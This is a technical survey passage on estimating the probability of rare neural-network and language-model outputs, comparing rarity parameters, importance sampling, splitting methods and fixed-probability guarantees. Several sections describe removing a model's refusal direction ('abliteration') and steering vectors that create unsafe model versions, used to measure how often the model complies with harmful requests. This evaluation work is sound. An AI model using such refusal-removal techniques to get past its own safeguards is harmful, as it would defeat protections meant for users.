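Suppose the input is a fixed point x₀ plus noise of standard deviation σ, and let D now be the distance from x₀ to the nearest input that triggers the event. The event lies outside the ball of radius D around x₀, so p is at most the probability that the noise leaves that ball. This is exp(−D²/2σ²) times a power of D/σ. The event also contains a small wedge that touches the nearest point, and the probability of the wedge is exp(−D²/2σ²) times some power of σ. After taking logarithms, the powers are negligible, and

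σ² log p → −D²/2 as σ → 0.

The leading behaviour of log p therefore depends only on the distance to the nearest decision boundary, not on how much of the surrounding space lies beyond it. With ten inputs and D = 6σ, for example, an event on one side of a flat boundary has probability 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the boundary surrounds x₀ on all sides at the same distance, the probability is 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, 85,000 times larger. The limit is the same in both cases, and a network with enough linear pieces can approximate the second as closely as desired.

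The distance D, known as the minimum adversarial distortion, was already a standard measure of robustness. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) argued for estimating a probability instead, because the distance gives little information about how common the harmful inputs are. As the noise shrinks to zero, the leading term of log p depends on the harmful inputs only through D, so it loses the extra information that the probability provides.

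### What raising the threshold measures

A piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces grows at most linearly, so a very high output requires an input far from the origin. At that distance, the network's constant terms, or biases, become negligible. *Achieving Efficiency in Black-box Simulation of Distribution Tails with Self-structuring Importance Samplers* (Deo and Murthy, 2021) makes this precise for ReLU networks. If the input is multiplied by n and the output is divided by n, the result tends, as n grows, to the output of the same network with every bias set to zero.

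Let s be the largest output of this bias-free network over all inputs of length 1. It is the fastest rate at which g eventually grows along any ray from the origin. The nearest input with g(x) ≥ γ is about γ/s from the origin, and log p is close to −γ²/(2s²). Neither approximation depends on what the network does at moderate distances, including the boundaries it learned from its training data.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf show in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) that a ray from the origin eventually enters one linear region and stays there. Under a mild condition on the weights, the network's confidence in some class tends to 100% along almost every such ray. They regard this as a defect, because a classifier should not be certain about inputs unlike any it was trained on. Their theorem assumes an unbounded input space,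 so it does not directly cover images. For a classifier with unbounded inputs, raising the threshold moves the family into these outer regions, where high confidence is an artefact of extrapolation.

### One small network under both limits

A network with one input and four hidden units shows how far apart the limits can be:

g(x) = max(−x, 0)/6 + max(x − 4, 0) − 2·max(x − 6, 0) + max(x − 8, 0).

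The function g(x) increases slowly and without bound as x decreases from zero. For positive x, it is zero except for a tent between 4 and 8 that peaks at 2. Let X be standard normal and let the event be g(X) ≥ 1. The event occurs when X is between 5 and 7 or below −6, and its probability p is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The dominating points are 5 and −6, and the two-part mixture needs about 1,200 runs for a 10% relative error.

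| | Shrink the noise | Raise the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | Threshold at 1 | Noise at σ = 1 |
| Leading behaviour of log p | −12.5/σ² | −18γ² |
| Part of the network that determines it | The tent, at x = 5 | The slope to the left of zero |
| Share of the original p from that part | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Once γ exceeds 2, only the left slope reaches the threshold, and the tent no longer does. A sampler that draws from N(−6γ, 1) is therefore logarithmically efficient as the threshold rises. At γ = 1, the problem of interest, the sampler almost never draws a point in the tent, so its estimate settles near 10⁻⁹, about 290 times too low.

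In this example, the part of the network that dominates p in the shrinking-noise limit also dominates at σ = 1, but a small change to g can make the two differ. If we add a spike that lifts g above 1 only for x between 4.5 and 4.501, it contributes about 5% of p at σ = 1. Its share grows as the noise shrinks because the spike is nearer to zero than the tent. The share reaches one half when σ is about 0.72 and p is about 3 × 10⁻¹², and it tends to 100% in the limit.

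Even neighbouring members of the threshold family can differ sharply. At a threshold of 0.5, over 99% of the probability comes from the left slope, and at a threshold of 1, over 99% comes from the tent. This matters for methods that use common events to learn about rare ones. Deo and Murthy propose a sampler that draws ordinary inputs, stretches each by a factor that depends on the ratio of the target threshold to a lower one, runs the model on the stretched inputs and corrects the estimate with weights. It needs no dominating points and treats the model as a black box. They prove logarithmic efficiency for a wide class of input distributions, because the inputs that cause the event at two high thresholds have the same shape after rescaling. They illustrate this with a small ReLU network whose biases are all zero, so its output scales exactly. A network with biases has this property only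 far from the origin, and the theorem gives no way to tell whether a given threshold is high enough.

### Whether either limit resembles the event of interest

The noise family is the better match when a developer wants to know how a classifier responds to small disturbances of a particular input. The event stays the same, and the developer may well want its probability at several noise levels, for instance to compare two sensors. The limit is still an extreme case, because only the nearest failure matters there.

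It is a poorer match when the developer cares about a whole population of inputs. One could model the population as a large set of examples with Gaussian noise around each, and the efficiency theorem for rising thresholds extends to such mixtures. But as the noise shrinks, p tends to the fraction of examples that trigger the event without noise. If no example does, p tends to zero, and the limiting behavior of log p depends on the example closest to a boundary, even if that example is one unusual record among thousands.

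The threshold family makes sense when people care about the output at many levels. Deo and Murthy apply it to large losses on a loan portfolio in which a neural network models the risk, and a bank has reason to ask about larger losses. For a classifier, raising the threshold changes the question from how often the network is wrong to how often it is wrong by a wide margin. The most likely inputs that produce wide-margin errors need not resemble the most likely inputs that produce any error, as the tent and the slope illustrate.

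A classifier's developer can still use thresholds that approach the event from below. Webb and colleagues use multilevel splitting to estimate the probability p that noise changes an image classifier's prediction. They draw noisy images, keep the tenth in which the best wrong class comes closest to winning, and set the first level at the lowest score among those kept. They then replace the discarded images with copies of the kept ones, move each copy at random without letting its score fall below the level, and repeat until the level reaches zero, where the prediction changes. They estimate p as the product of the fractions kept. The method ran on networks for small images, including one with about two million parameters, and agreed with naive sampling wherever the event was common enough to check. Its levels stop at the event, so the estimate does not depend on how the network behaves at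 higher thresholds.

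## Candidate rarity parameters for a language model and one token

A language model reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If the model always outputs the token with the highest logit, the developer's p is the probability that the target token has the highest logit on a random prompt. Wu and Hilton (2024) posed the problem of estimating this probability for small transformers and a formally specified distribution of prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

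The margin is the target's logit minus the largest logit among all other tokens, so the target wins when the margin is positive. There are at least six candidates for a rarity parameter:

| Candidate | What changes | What happens to p | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher margin threshold | The event | Reaches exactly zero at a finite threshold | Yes |
| Longer prompts | The inputs | Tends to zero for some models and not for others | Yes |
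| Inputs tilted away from the event | The inputs | Tends to zero | Yes |
| Lower sampling temperature | The choice of output | Tends to zero for one losing prompt, but to the original p over random prompts | Same weights |
| Rarer target tokens | The event | Stops at the last token in the vocabulary | Yes |
| A path of models | The model | Stops at the original p | No |

The examples below use prompts of 20 tokens, with 1,000 equally likely tokens at each position.

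### A higher margin threshold

Requiring the target token to win by at least γ is the closest analogue of a loss threshold in finance. Setting γ to zero recovers the original event, apart from exact ties, and raising γ changes neither the model nor the prompts. But p(γ) reaches exactly zero at a finite γ, for two separate reasons.

The first is that there are only 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible prompts. One of them has the largest margin, and no prompt exceeds it.

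The second reason would hold even with infinitely many prompts. Transformers normally apply layer normalisation just before they compute the logits. This step subtracts the mean from a vector of d activations and divides by the standard deviation, so the squares of the resulting numbers add up to at most d. Write z for the normalised vector. The logit of token v is then u_v·z + c_v, where u_v and c_v are fixed by training. For the target t and any other token w,

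margin ≤ (u_t − u_w)·z + c_t − c_w ≤ √d·|u_t − u_w| + c_t − c_w.

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the prompt. If d is 768, the two vectors are a distance of 2 apart, and the constants are equal, then no prompt, however long, gives a margin above 55. Replacing the tokens with arbitrary continuous vectors doesn't raise this bound. The ReLU networks of the previous section had no such bound because their outputs could grow without limit.

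Because the number of prompts is finite, p also has a smallest possible nonzero value. Each prompt has probability 10⁻⁶⁰, and p is the number of triggering prompts times 10⁻⁶⁰, so p is either zero or at least 10⁻⁶⁰. If the tokens are not equally likely, the smallest possible nonzero value is the probability of the least likely prompt.

Naive sampling needs about 10¹² runs to measure a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ to within 10%, so this floor lies some 50 orders of magnitude below anything brute force can check. Between these levels, p(γ) may follow a smooth trend. For example, if the margins of random prompts look like draws from a normal distribution with mean −12 and standard deviation 2, p is 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ at γ = 0 and falls to 10⁻⁶⁰ when γ is about 21. If a sampler could shift the margin as N(γ, 1) shifted the normal variable in the Gaussian example, it would need only about 2,000 runs for 10%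 accuracy even at that γ, and its logarithmic ratio would be 1.98.

A trend of this kind could be useful, but the formal criteria don't describe it. Every estimator with finite variance has bounded relative error over a finite set of probabilities, just as it does for a single probability, so a meaningful claim about the range would have to include the value of the bound. Brute force can confirm the trend only over roughly its first ten orders of magnitude, and wide-margin prompts may differ from narrow-margin ones, as in the example of the tent and the slope.

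### Longer prompts

Lengthening the prompt to k tokens removes the floor, since 1,000⁻ᵏ tends to zero. Whether p does so depends on the model.

In a transformer with one attention layer and no information about token positions, attention at the last token takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, with each token's weight proportional to the exponential of its score. If every score lies between −B and B, no token's weight in a prompt of k tokens can exceed e²ᴮ/k. For B = 5 this bound is about 22,000/k, so in a prompt of 2.2 million random tokens, no token has more than about 1% of the weight.

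The average then settles near a fixed value that depends only on the last token, so the margin has 1,000 possible limits. If the target wins in seven of them and no limit is a tie, p tends to 0.007. If the target loses in all of them, p falls exponentially in k or becomes exactly zero. In the exponential case, k is a genuine rarity parameter, and the problem resembles the sums of many observations for which Siegmund designed his sampler.

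Even then, no single token matters in the limit, while one token can receive most of the attention in a prompt of 20 tokens. Real models also use position information, which lets recent tokens keep their influence, and many have a maximum prompt length.

Output length is no better as a rarity parameter. If the event is that a token appears somewhere in a sampled response, allowing a longer response cannot make the event less likely.

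### Tilting the input distribution

A researcher can also keep the model and the event fixed and make the triggering prompts less common. One way is to multiply each prompt's probability by exp(−θ × margin) and rescale so the probabilities sum to 1. Setting θ = 0 gives the original distribution. As θ grows, p tends to zero but never reaches it, if some prompt triggers the target and another gives it a negative margin. This is a true limit for a fixed model, but the decay rate of p depends on only two of the 10⁶⁰ margins, the smallest among the triggering prompts and the smallest overall.

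A more natural tilt makes certain tokens rarer, much as Heidelberger's reliability example makes component failures rarer. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 tokens are unusual words, so each position holds an unusual word with probability ε = 5%. The target wins in two cases:

- The prompt ends with one particular pair of unusual words, which has probability 10⁻⁶.
- At least eight of the 20 tokens are unusual words, which has probability 2.9 × 10⁻⁶.

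The second case accounts for about three quarters of p. But as ε shrinks, the first case falls like ε² and the second like ε⁸. At ε = 1%, p is 4 × 10⁻⁸, and over 99.9% of it comes from the first case.

Suppose a sampler adds the pair to the end of half its prompts and draws the other half from the original distribution. Its relative variance tends to 1 as ε shrinks, so it meets the stronger of the two criteria, bounded relative error. But at the original ε of 5%, the case the developer wants to solve, it needs about 38 million runs for a 10% relative error, while naive sampling needs 26 million.

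A family of input distributions makes most sense when the developer expects the inputs to change. Wu and Hilton cite distribution shift as a motive for their work because it can make a model's worst behaviour much more likely. But their concern is shifts that make the event common, whereas in a rarity limit its probability falls toward zero.

### Lower sampling temperature

Many deployed models draw the next token at random instead of always taking the most likely one. At temperature T, a token's probability is proportional to exp(logit/T). If the target's logit is Δ below the top token's on some prompt, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(−Δ/T). With a gap of 5, this is 0.7% at T = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at T = 0.25. The target's probability stays positive but tends to zero as T falls to zero, so 1/T is a rarity parameter for that prompt. However, simulation is unnecessary because one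 run of the model gives all the logits and hence the exact probability.

Averaging over random prompts gives a different limit. As T falls, the target's probability tends to 1 on prompts where it is the most likely token and to 0 on prompts where another token is more likely. Ignoring ties, the average therefore tends to the original p, the probability that the target is the top token on a random prompt. Lowering the temperature turns the random-output problem into the top-token problem and then has no further effect.

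For a long response to a fixed prompt, simulation is necessary and the limit as T falls to zero exists. At each step, the chosen token's logit is below the highest logit by some gap, possibly zero. As T falls, the probability of a whole response behaves like exp(−total gap/T), where the total gap is the sum over all steps. The decay rate of p is therefore the smallest total gap among the responses that count as the event.

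Like shrinking the noise around an input, this ignores the number of ways to fail. Suppose one bad response has a total gap of 18 and a million others each have a gap of 25, and ignore differences in the scaling factors that make the probabilities add up to 1. At T = 1, the million together are about 900 times as likely as the single response. At T = 0.25, the single response is over a million times as likely as the million combined. A developer who deploys the model at T = 1 would therefore learn from the limit about the single response, even though the others are together a much more likely source of failure.

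### Rarer target tokens

A researcher can also rank all the tokens in the vocabulary by top-token probability, from highest to lowest, instead of changing the problem for one token. The model and the prompts stay the same, and somebody might want to know any of these probabilities. They add up to 1, so the token in place r has a probability of at most 1/r. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 50,257 tokens, so its rarest one has a probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁵, and possibly zero. The list ends there, because extending it would take a larger vocabulary and therefore another model.

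The order also gives no information about the geometry of the events. Two buffer sizes or two loss thresholds define nested events, whereas neighbouring tokens on the list may have the highest logit on unrelated prompts, so an estimator that works for one token can fail for the next. The researcher also has to know the tokens' probabilities to order them.

Even so, the list is useful as a set of test problems. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal et al., 2026) uses a similar family for sampled text, where the event is that a given token appears anywhere in the response. The paper computes reference probabilities for the whole vocabulary at once. At each position of an ordinary response, it records the probability the model gives to each token that has not yet appeared. A token's probability of appearing is the expected sum of its recorded probabilities. This works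 down to 10⁻⁹ because a token contributes to the sum even if the model never outputs it. With such a list, a researcher can plot an estimator's error against p and look for a trend without assuming that it continues indefinitely as p shrinks.

### A path between two models

The last candidate changes the model. Pernice and Aranguri, in the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, start from Qwen 3 4B, a model trained to refuse harmful requests, and an "abliterated" version with the internal direction that produces refusals removed. They blend the two models' logits at every token:

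logits(α) = (1 − α) × abliterated logits + α × original logits.

At α = 0 the blend is the abliterated model, which often complies with harmful requests, and at α = 1 it is the original model. The compliance rate is measured at values of α where it is high enough to observe but below 50%. A straight line is then fitted to the logarithm of the rate and extended to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

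A simple case suggests why a straight line might fit. If the model had only two possible outputs, one compliant and one not, the log odds of compliance would be exactly linear in α. When compliance is rare, the odds and the probability are nearly equal, so the log probability would be nearly linear too. Real responses consist of many tokens and can comply in many ways, so this argument doesn't hold in general, and Pernice and Aranguri describe the linear relation as empirical.

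They tested the method on prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, keeping those with no compliant answer in 100 attempts. They then measured how well it separated the prompts with at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts from those with none. It matched naive sampling with up to 30 times fewer responses and beat importance sampling. This is good evidence that the method ranks prompts well, but a method could rank them perfectly and still be wrong about every rate by a factor of ten. The importance sampler also used the abliterated model without adjusting it to reduce the variance.

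The drawback of α as a rarity parameter is that the path stops at the original model, where p is small but not zero. A researcher could continue past α = 1, and p would tend to zero if the trend held. But those models exaggerate the difference between the original and its abliterated version, and nobody plans to deploy them. The method needs only the range from α = 0 to α = 1, and its accuracy depends on how straight the line is there. Network width can also index a sequence of models, but making a network wider does not necessarily make p small.

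### What researchers vary in practice

Several papers from 2026 estimate the probabilities of rare events in sampled text. They usually fix the prompt, and the randomness comes from sampling the response tokens. They all vary something, mostly to help the sampler find the event.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues study an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. They use one prompt and a fixed length of 100 tokens, and estimate how often the story is very hard to read or has an unusually high or low probability under the model. To reach these extremes, they multiply each story's probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is the readability score or the log-probability. They sample from the resulting distribution by repeatedly cutting a story at some point, letting the model write a new ending, and accepting or rejecting the result.

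The tilt λ is a sampling device, not a rarity parameter. The researchers sampled at many values of λ, then combined and reweighted the samples to recover the distribution at λ = 0. With about 400 million generated tokens for each score, they estimated probabilities orders of magnitude below what direct sampling could reach with the same number of tokens. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of the most extreme estimates by nearly 100%, so these are reliable only to about an order of magnitude. In the paper's main text, the researchers take no limit in rarity and claim no asymptotic efficiency.

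Their samples also show the risk of raising a threshold. Many of the least readable stories consisted of one syllable repeated dozens of times, which is nothing like the training data, yet the model gave them a fairly high probability. Somebody interested in moderately difficult prose would learn little from these stories. The researchers also cap the readability score at 15.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. The model, the request and the judge that labels answers as harmful stay fixed. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, sample from that version and correct with importance weights. They vary the strength of the added vector, the number of tokens before the original model takes over,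 and the share of the original model mixed in at each step. They choose one combination using a tenth of the requests and apply it to all of them.

Setting the strength to zero gives the original model, so this is another path of models that ends at the one the developer is asking about. Unlike the logit path, it involves no extrapolation, because the weights correct for the difference between the models. The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That comparison covers probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴ and excludes requests for which the 10,000 samples contained no harmful answer. The paper also reports much smaller values, such as 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request to Phi-4, which are too small to check with 10,000 samples. Its main text does not discuss how the variance grows as harmful answers get rarer.

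Other methods steer the response while the model is writing it. In twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the sampler keeps many partial responses and copies the ones that a learned function rates as likely to end in the target. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng developed an adaptive multilevel version for rare events in August 2026. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), two months later, they and Gustavo Didier proposed a method that needs no learned function. It groups partial responses by the model's internal activations, and later by a score for the target behaviour. It gives each group about the same number of continuations and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased.

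The October paper proves asymptotic results in a different limit, where the event stays fixed and the number of samples N grows. The error, multiplied by √N, then approaches a normal distribution with variance σ². The method beats naive sampling exactly when σ² is below p(1−p). This comparison requires only a single event rather than a family of events, but it doesn't show how σ²/p² changes as p falls.

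In one experiment with toxic stories, where p was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best version needed about half as many samples as naive sampling. That gain implies a relative variance of about 37,000 per sample, so an estimate from the full budget of 14,336 samples has a relative error of about 160%. The reference value is also rough because it comes from about 13 toxic stories among a million.

Liu and colleagues also vary a threshold, but they lower it, which makes the event more common. After sampling for a toxicity score of at least 5, they reuse the same responses for thresholds of 4.5, 4 and 3. Lowering the threshold raises p from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. At the lowest threshold, the versions that use internal activations gave estimates within about 2% of the reference. Two methods that had tuned their samplers to the original event gave estimates about 60% too low. The experiment tests the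 practical question of whether old samples remain usable under a broader definition of harm.

Splitting methods raise a threshold through a series of levels, but the levels stop at the target, so they do not define a sequence of ever rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) and *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) both build on the kind of splitting that Webb and colleagues used on image classifiers.

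Yang and colleagues explain why the classical approach is hard to transfer to language models. Textbook problems define the event by a score above a threshold and use the same score to guide the sampler towards it. An event such as "the agent deleted important data" either happens or does not, with no graded score to guide the sampler. Scoring a partial response by its chance of ending in the event would require solving the original problem, because before the first token that score is p itself. For GPT-2, it would also require summing over about 10⁴⁷ possible responses, even with responses of only ten tokens. They add that the classical samplers with proven asymptotic efficiency rely on strong modelling assumptions and low-dimensional structure. Their method keeps the yes-or-no event and uses a separate, differentiable score only to train the sampler, so changing that score does not alter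 the probability being estimated.

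## Guarantees that hold at a fixed probability

A developer may not need a rarity parameter at all. Theoretical computer scientists routinely prove how many Monte Carlo runs one problem needs, with explicit constants and no limit in p. They use the (ε, δ) guarantee, which requires an estimate p̂ to satisfy

P(|p̂ − p| > εp) ≤ δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the estimate is within 10% of p at least 99% of the time. On this view, a theorem already covers the problem at hand, so neither the asymptotic criteria nor a ranking of estimators on test problems is necessary.

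### From relative variance to a number of runs

Write v for the relative variance of one run. The average of n independent runs then has variance vp²/n. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random variable lands further than d from its mean with probability at most its variance divided by d². Setting d = εp gives a failure probability of at most v/(nε²), so

n = v/(δε²)

runs are enough. For the sampler N(6, 1) and the event N > 6, v is 6.9, so 69,000 runs give 10% accuracy with 99% confidence. The 700 runs quoted earlier for this sampler only bring the standard deviation down to 10%.

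Chebyshev's inequality is wasteful when δ is small. Reducing the failure probability to one in a million would take 690 million runs. The usual remedy is to take a median of means:

1. Split the runs into groups of 8v/ε². By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average misses p by more than εp with probability at most 1/8.
2. Return the median of 2j + 1 group averages. The median can miss by that much only if at least j + 1 groups do, which has probability at most about (7/16)ʲ.

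The median of means takes about 19.35·v·ln(1/δ)/ε² runs in total, which grows with the logarithm of 1/δ instead of 1/δ itself. *Improving Monte Carlo randomized approximation schemes* (Huber, 2014) lowered the constant to 6.96 by multiplying each group's average by a random factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. *An optimal (ε,δ)-approximation scheme for the mean of random variables* (Huber, 2017) lowered it to 2 with a method that makes a rough estimate first, then pulls extreme values towards it before averaging. The 2017 paper also proved that no method can have a smaller leading constant if it must work for every distribution with relative variance v. In the Gaussian example with δ at one in a million, the median of means takes about 190,000 runs and the 2017 method about 41,000.

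All these formulas require a numerical upper bound on v for the problem at hand, which bounded relative error does not supply.

### Stopping after a set number of hits

For naive sampling, v is about 1/p, so the formula for n contains the unknown p. Fixing the number of hits and letting the number of runs vary avoids this problem. Dagum, Karp, Luby and Ross devised a stopping rule that does this, and Huber (2013) improved on it with the Gamma Bernoulli approximation scheme in *An unbiased estimate for the probability of heads on a coin*. After every run, the scheme adds an exponential random number with mean 1 to a running total R. It stops at the k-th hit and returns (k − 1)/R.

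The random increments turn the runs into a Poisson process, in which points arrive at random times at an average rate of one per unit of time. Keeping only the hits leaves a Poisson process with rate p. The product pR therefore has a gamma distribution that depends on k but not on p, so the distribution of the relative error doesn't depend on p either. The estimate is unbiased, and its relative variance is exactly 1/(k − 2). For 10% accuracy with 95% confidence, Huber's scheme needs 388 hits, while the earlier rule needs 1,167.

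The random increments are convenient but not needed to bound the relative variance. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) notes that the estimator (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of runs up to the k-th hit, has relative variance below 1/(k − 2) for every p.

The expected number of runs is k/p. At p = 10⁻⁸, 388 hits take 39 billion runs, and if the network can never produce the target, the procedure never stops. A cleverer rule would not help much. Huber proves that any method that meets the guarantee for every p up to one half, using only hits and misses, needs on average at least

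(1 + 2ε)(1 − δ)·ln((2 − δ)/δ)/(5ε²p)

runs. For the same accuracy and confidence this is about 84/p, or 8 billion runs at p = 10⁻⁸. The proof turns the estimator into a test of whether the probability is p or p/(1 + ε)², and Wald's sequential test uses the fewest runs on average for such a decision. Gajek, Niemiro and Pokarowski (2013) obtain a similar result for mean-square error, where the expected number of hits must be at least about 1/ε² as p tends to zero. More recent work has not changed the order of the cost for rare events. Huber (2022), in *Tight relative estimation in the mean of Bernoulli random variables*, improves on the gamma scheme when p is bounded away from zero.

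This lower bound does not apply to the constant estimator, but only because that estimator is wrong for other values of p. The guarantee covers the set of all coins with an unknown bias, but the set does not have to be ordered by rarity.

Similar rules exist for comparing two rare probabilities, such as the rates at which two versions of a model produce the target. *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* (Mendo, 2026) gives a procedure for estimating the ratio p₁/p₂. It repeatedly picks one of the two versions at random and runs it until there is a hit, then records which version produced the hit. The first version produced it with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂), so the odds are p₁/p₂. Waiting for r + 1 hits from the first version and then r − 1 from the second gives an unbiased estimate of the ratio, with relative variance below 1/(r − 1) whatever the two probabilities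 are. For a relative error of 10%, r is 101. If the probabilities are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, this takes about 11 million prompts for each version. Mendo shows that the procedure is close to the best possible efficiency when both probabilities are small, but the number of prompts it needs still grows in inverse proportion to them.

### Sample sizes from a divergence

Importance sampling can beat 1/p because it uses the weights as well as the hits. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, express the required number of runs through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Let f_A be the original distribution conditioned on the event, and let Y be a draw from it. The divergence is

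D = E[log(f_A(Y)/g(Y))].

It is zero if the sampler g equals f_A, the ideal sampler, and grows as g gives less probability to typical members of the event. About exp(D) runs are necessary and sufficient for p̂/p to be close to 1, provided that the logarithm inside the expectation stays close to its mean. More exactly, with n = exp(D + t) runs,

E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2·√P(log(f_A(Y)/g(Y)) > D + t/2).

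A matching bound shows that with exp(D − t) runs, the estimate is probably far too low. Both bounds hold for a single event and a single sampler, and neither requires taking a limit.

We can check the theorem against naive sampling. If g is the original distribution f, then f_A/g equals 1/p everywhere on the event, so D = log(1/p) and exp(D) = 1/p, as expected. Because the logarithm is constant, the square-root term is zero and the error is at most e^(−t/4). Reducing this bound to 10% takes 10,000/p runs, although the variance formula shows that 100/p are enough. The theorem is therefore more useful for estimating the order of magnitude than for choosing the number of runs. Chatterjee and Diaconis did not try to optimise the constants.

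For N(6, 1) and the event N > 6, exp(D) is about 6. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, and exp(D) is about 5 if the sampler flips coins that land heads 90% of the time. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a probability near 10⁻⁴⁵ and a sample size near 10²⁸ here, but neither number agrees with a direct calculation.

The divergence can be small even if the variance is large, or even infinite, because it depends on the logarithm of the weights. In the earlier example of the event N > 6 or N < −18, the lower piece doubles the second moment but barely changes D. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, study the normal sampler with the smallest divergence, which has the same mean and variance as the event's conditional distribution. For N > 6, its mean is 6.16, its standard deviation is 0.155, and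 exp(D) is only 1.5. But its relative variance is infinite, because g falls off much faster than f beyond the threshold, so the weights there grow without limit. This sampler fails both asymptotic criteria, and neither Chebyshev's inequality nor the median of means gives it a guarantee. Beh and colleagues prove that its estimates still converge as the threshold rises, however slowly the number of runs grows. They also conjecture that naive sampling may converge faster once there are enough runs for it to work.

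### Unions of events with known probabilities

The guarantee of Owen and colleagues for the probability that at least one of J events occurs has a short proof in a slightly weaker form. Let P_j be the probability of event j, and let B be the sum of all the P_j. Each run has three steps:

1. Pick an event j with probability P_j/B.
2. Draw an input conditional on that event.
3. Count the number S of events that this input triggers, and return B/S.

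The returned value has mean p and never exceeds B, so its second moment is at most Bp and its relative variance is at most B/p − 1. Since p is at least as large as the largest P_j, p is at least B/J, and the relative variance is at most J − 1. The squared relative error of an average of n runs is therefore at most (J − 1)/n for every such problem, which implies bounded relative error.

The bound can far exceed the actual error. In a power-grid problem with 5,772 events and a probability below 10⁻²², the bound on relative error is 76% for 10,000 runs, but Owen and colleagues estimated the actual relative error at about 0.24%. The error is this small because inputs rarely trigger several events at once, so nearly every run returns the same value. The sampler's estimate also cannot be zero. If no sampled input triggers more than one event, the estimate is B, which is then probably close to p.

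The idea came from computer science. Lecture notes from the University of Washington describe how Karp, Luby and Madras used it to count the solutions of logical formulas. Each formula is a list of alternatives, and each alternative fixes the values of a few variables. It is easy to calculate the probability that a random assignment satisfies one alternative, and to sample from the assignments that satisfy it.

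### The unknown variance of a trained network

A developer using importance sampling on a network usually knows neither v nor D, because both depend on where the triggering inputs are. Chatterjee and Diaconis concede that it "seems pointless" to ask a practitioner to calculate the sample size from the distribution that made sampling necessary.

The common substitute is to estimate the variance from the same samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check is unsound. For any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably have fallen below it by a certain number of runs, which is the same for every problem, however many runs the problem needs. In their proof this number is about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem mainly shows that the check is unsound in principle. They also give an example with ordinary sample sizes. When they used 100 flips of a fair coin to estimate a quantity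 for a coin with 70% heads, the estimated standard deviation was misleadingly small at sample sizes up to a million.

They suggest instead checking the largest single weight's share of the total, averaged over repetitions. A large share means the estimate depends on one draw. But the check fails if the sampler has not yet reached an important input. In their counterexample, one of N inputs holds half the probability, and the sampler draws all N equally often. After many runs, but far fewer than N, the weights seen so far are all equal, the largest share is tiny, and the estimate is half the true value.

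Counting hits does not reveal whether the sampler has missed part of the event. If q is the probability that the sampler produces the event, all n runs miss with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, and the developer can at least take a result of zero as a warning. Beh and colleagues show that q is at least exp(−D), so a sampler with a small divergence D hits often. But a sampler that hits often can still have a large divergence, because it can hit one part of the event on every second run and never reach the rest.

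### A bound on the weights

The problem goes away if the developer knows an upper limit M on the weight of every triggering input, including those that no sample has reached. Dividing each returned value by M gives a number between 0 and 1. The developer can then count each run as a hit with probability equal to that number and apply the gamma scheme. The chance of a hit is p/M, so the scheme takes kM/p runs on average, and the developer doesn't need to know p or the variance.

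If we sample from N(6, 1) to estimate the probability that N > 6, the largest weight is e⁻¹⁸, at the threshold, and M/p is 15.4. Getting the 388 hits therefore takes about 6,000 runs on average, compared with 390 billion for naive sampling at the same accuracy and confidence.

Dagum and colleagues have a more efficient procedure for values between 0 and 1, which Jones (2017), in *A New Approximation Scheme for Monte Carlo Applications*, describes. It makes a rough estimate of the mean μ, then estimates the variance σ² and uses both to set the final number of runs. Up to a constant factor, the expected cost is

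ln(2/δ)·max(σ², εμ)/(εμ)²,

and no method can do better by more than a constant factor. Estimating the variance from samples is legitimate here because the limit on the weights restricts how much an unseen value can matter.

Taking half of the sampler's draws from the original distribution limits the weights for any network, including a language model. Then g is at least f/2 everywhere, so no weight exceeds 2. But this makes μ equal to p/2, so the sampler needs at least of order 2/(εp) draws even if σ² is negligible. At ε = 0.1, that can be about a fifth of the 1/(ε²p) draws that naive sampling needs, but it still grows like 1/p. This is because an undiscovered region of probability εp would change the answer by a fraction ε, and ruling one out takes about 1/(εp) draws from the original distribution. To do much better, the developer needs information about the inputs that the sampler has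 not reached.

### A verified cover of the event

A cover is a larger set that is guaranteed to contain every triggering input. If the developer can calculate the cover's probability C and draw inputs from it, each run of the network on those inputs gives a hit with probability p/C. The number of runs needed is then proportional to C/p times log(1/δ)/ε², according to another set of notes from the University of Washington. Naive sampling is the special case in which the cover contains all inputs and C = 1.

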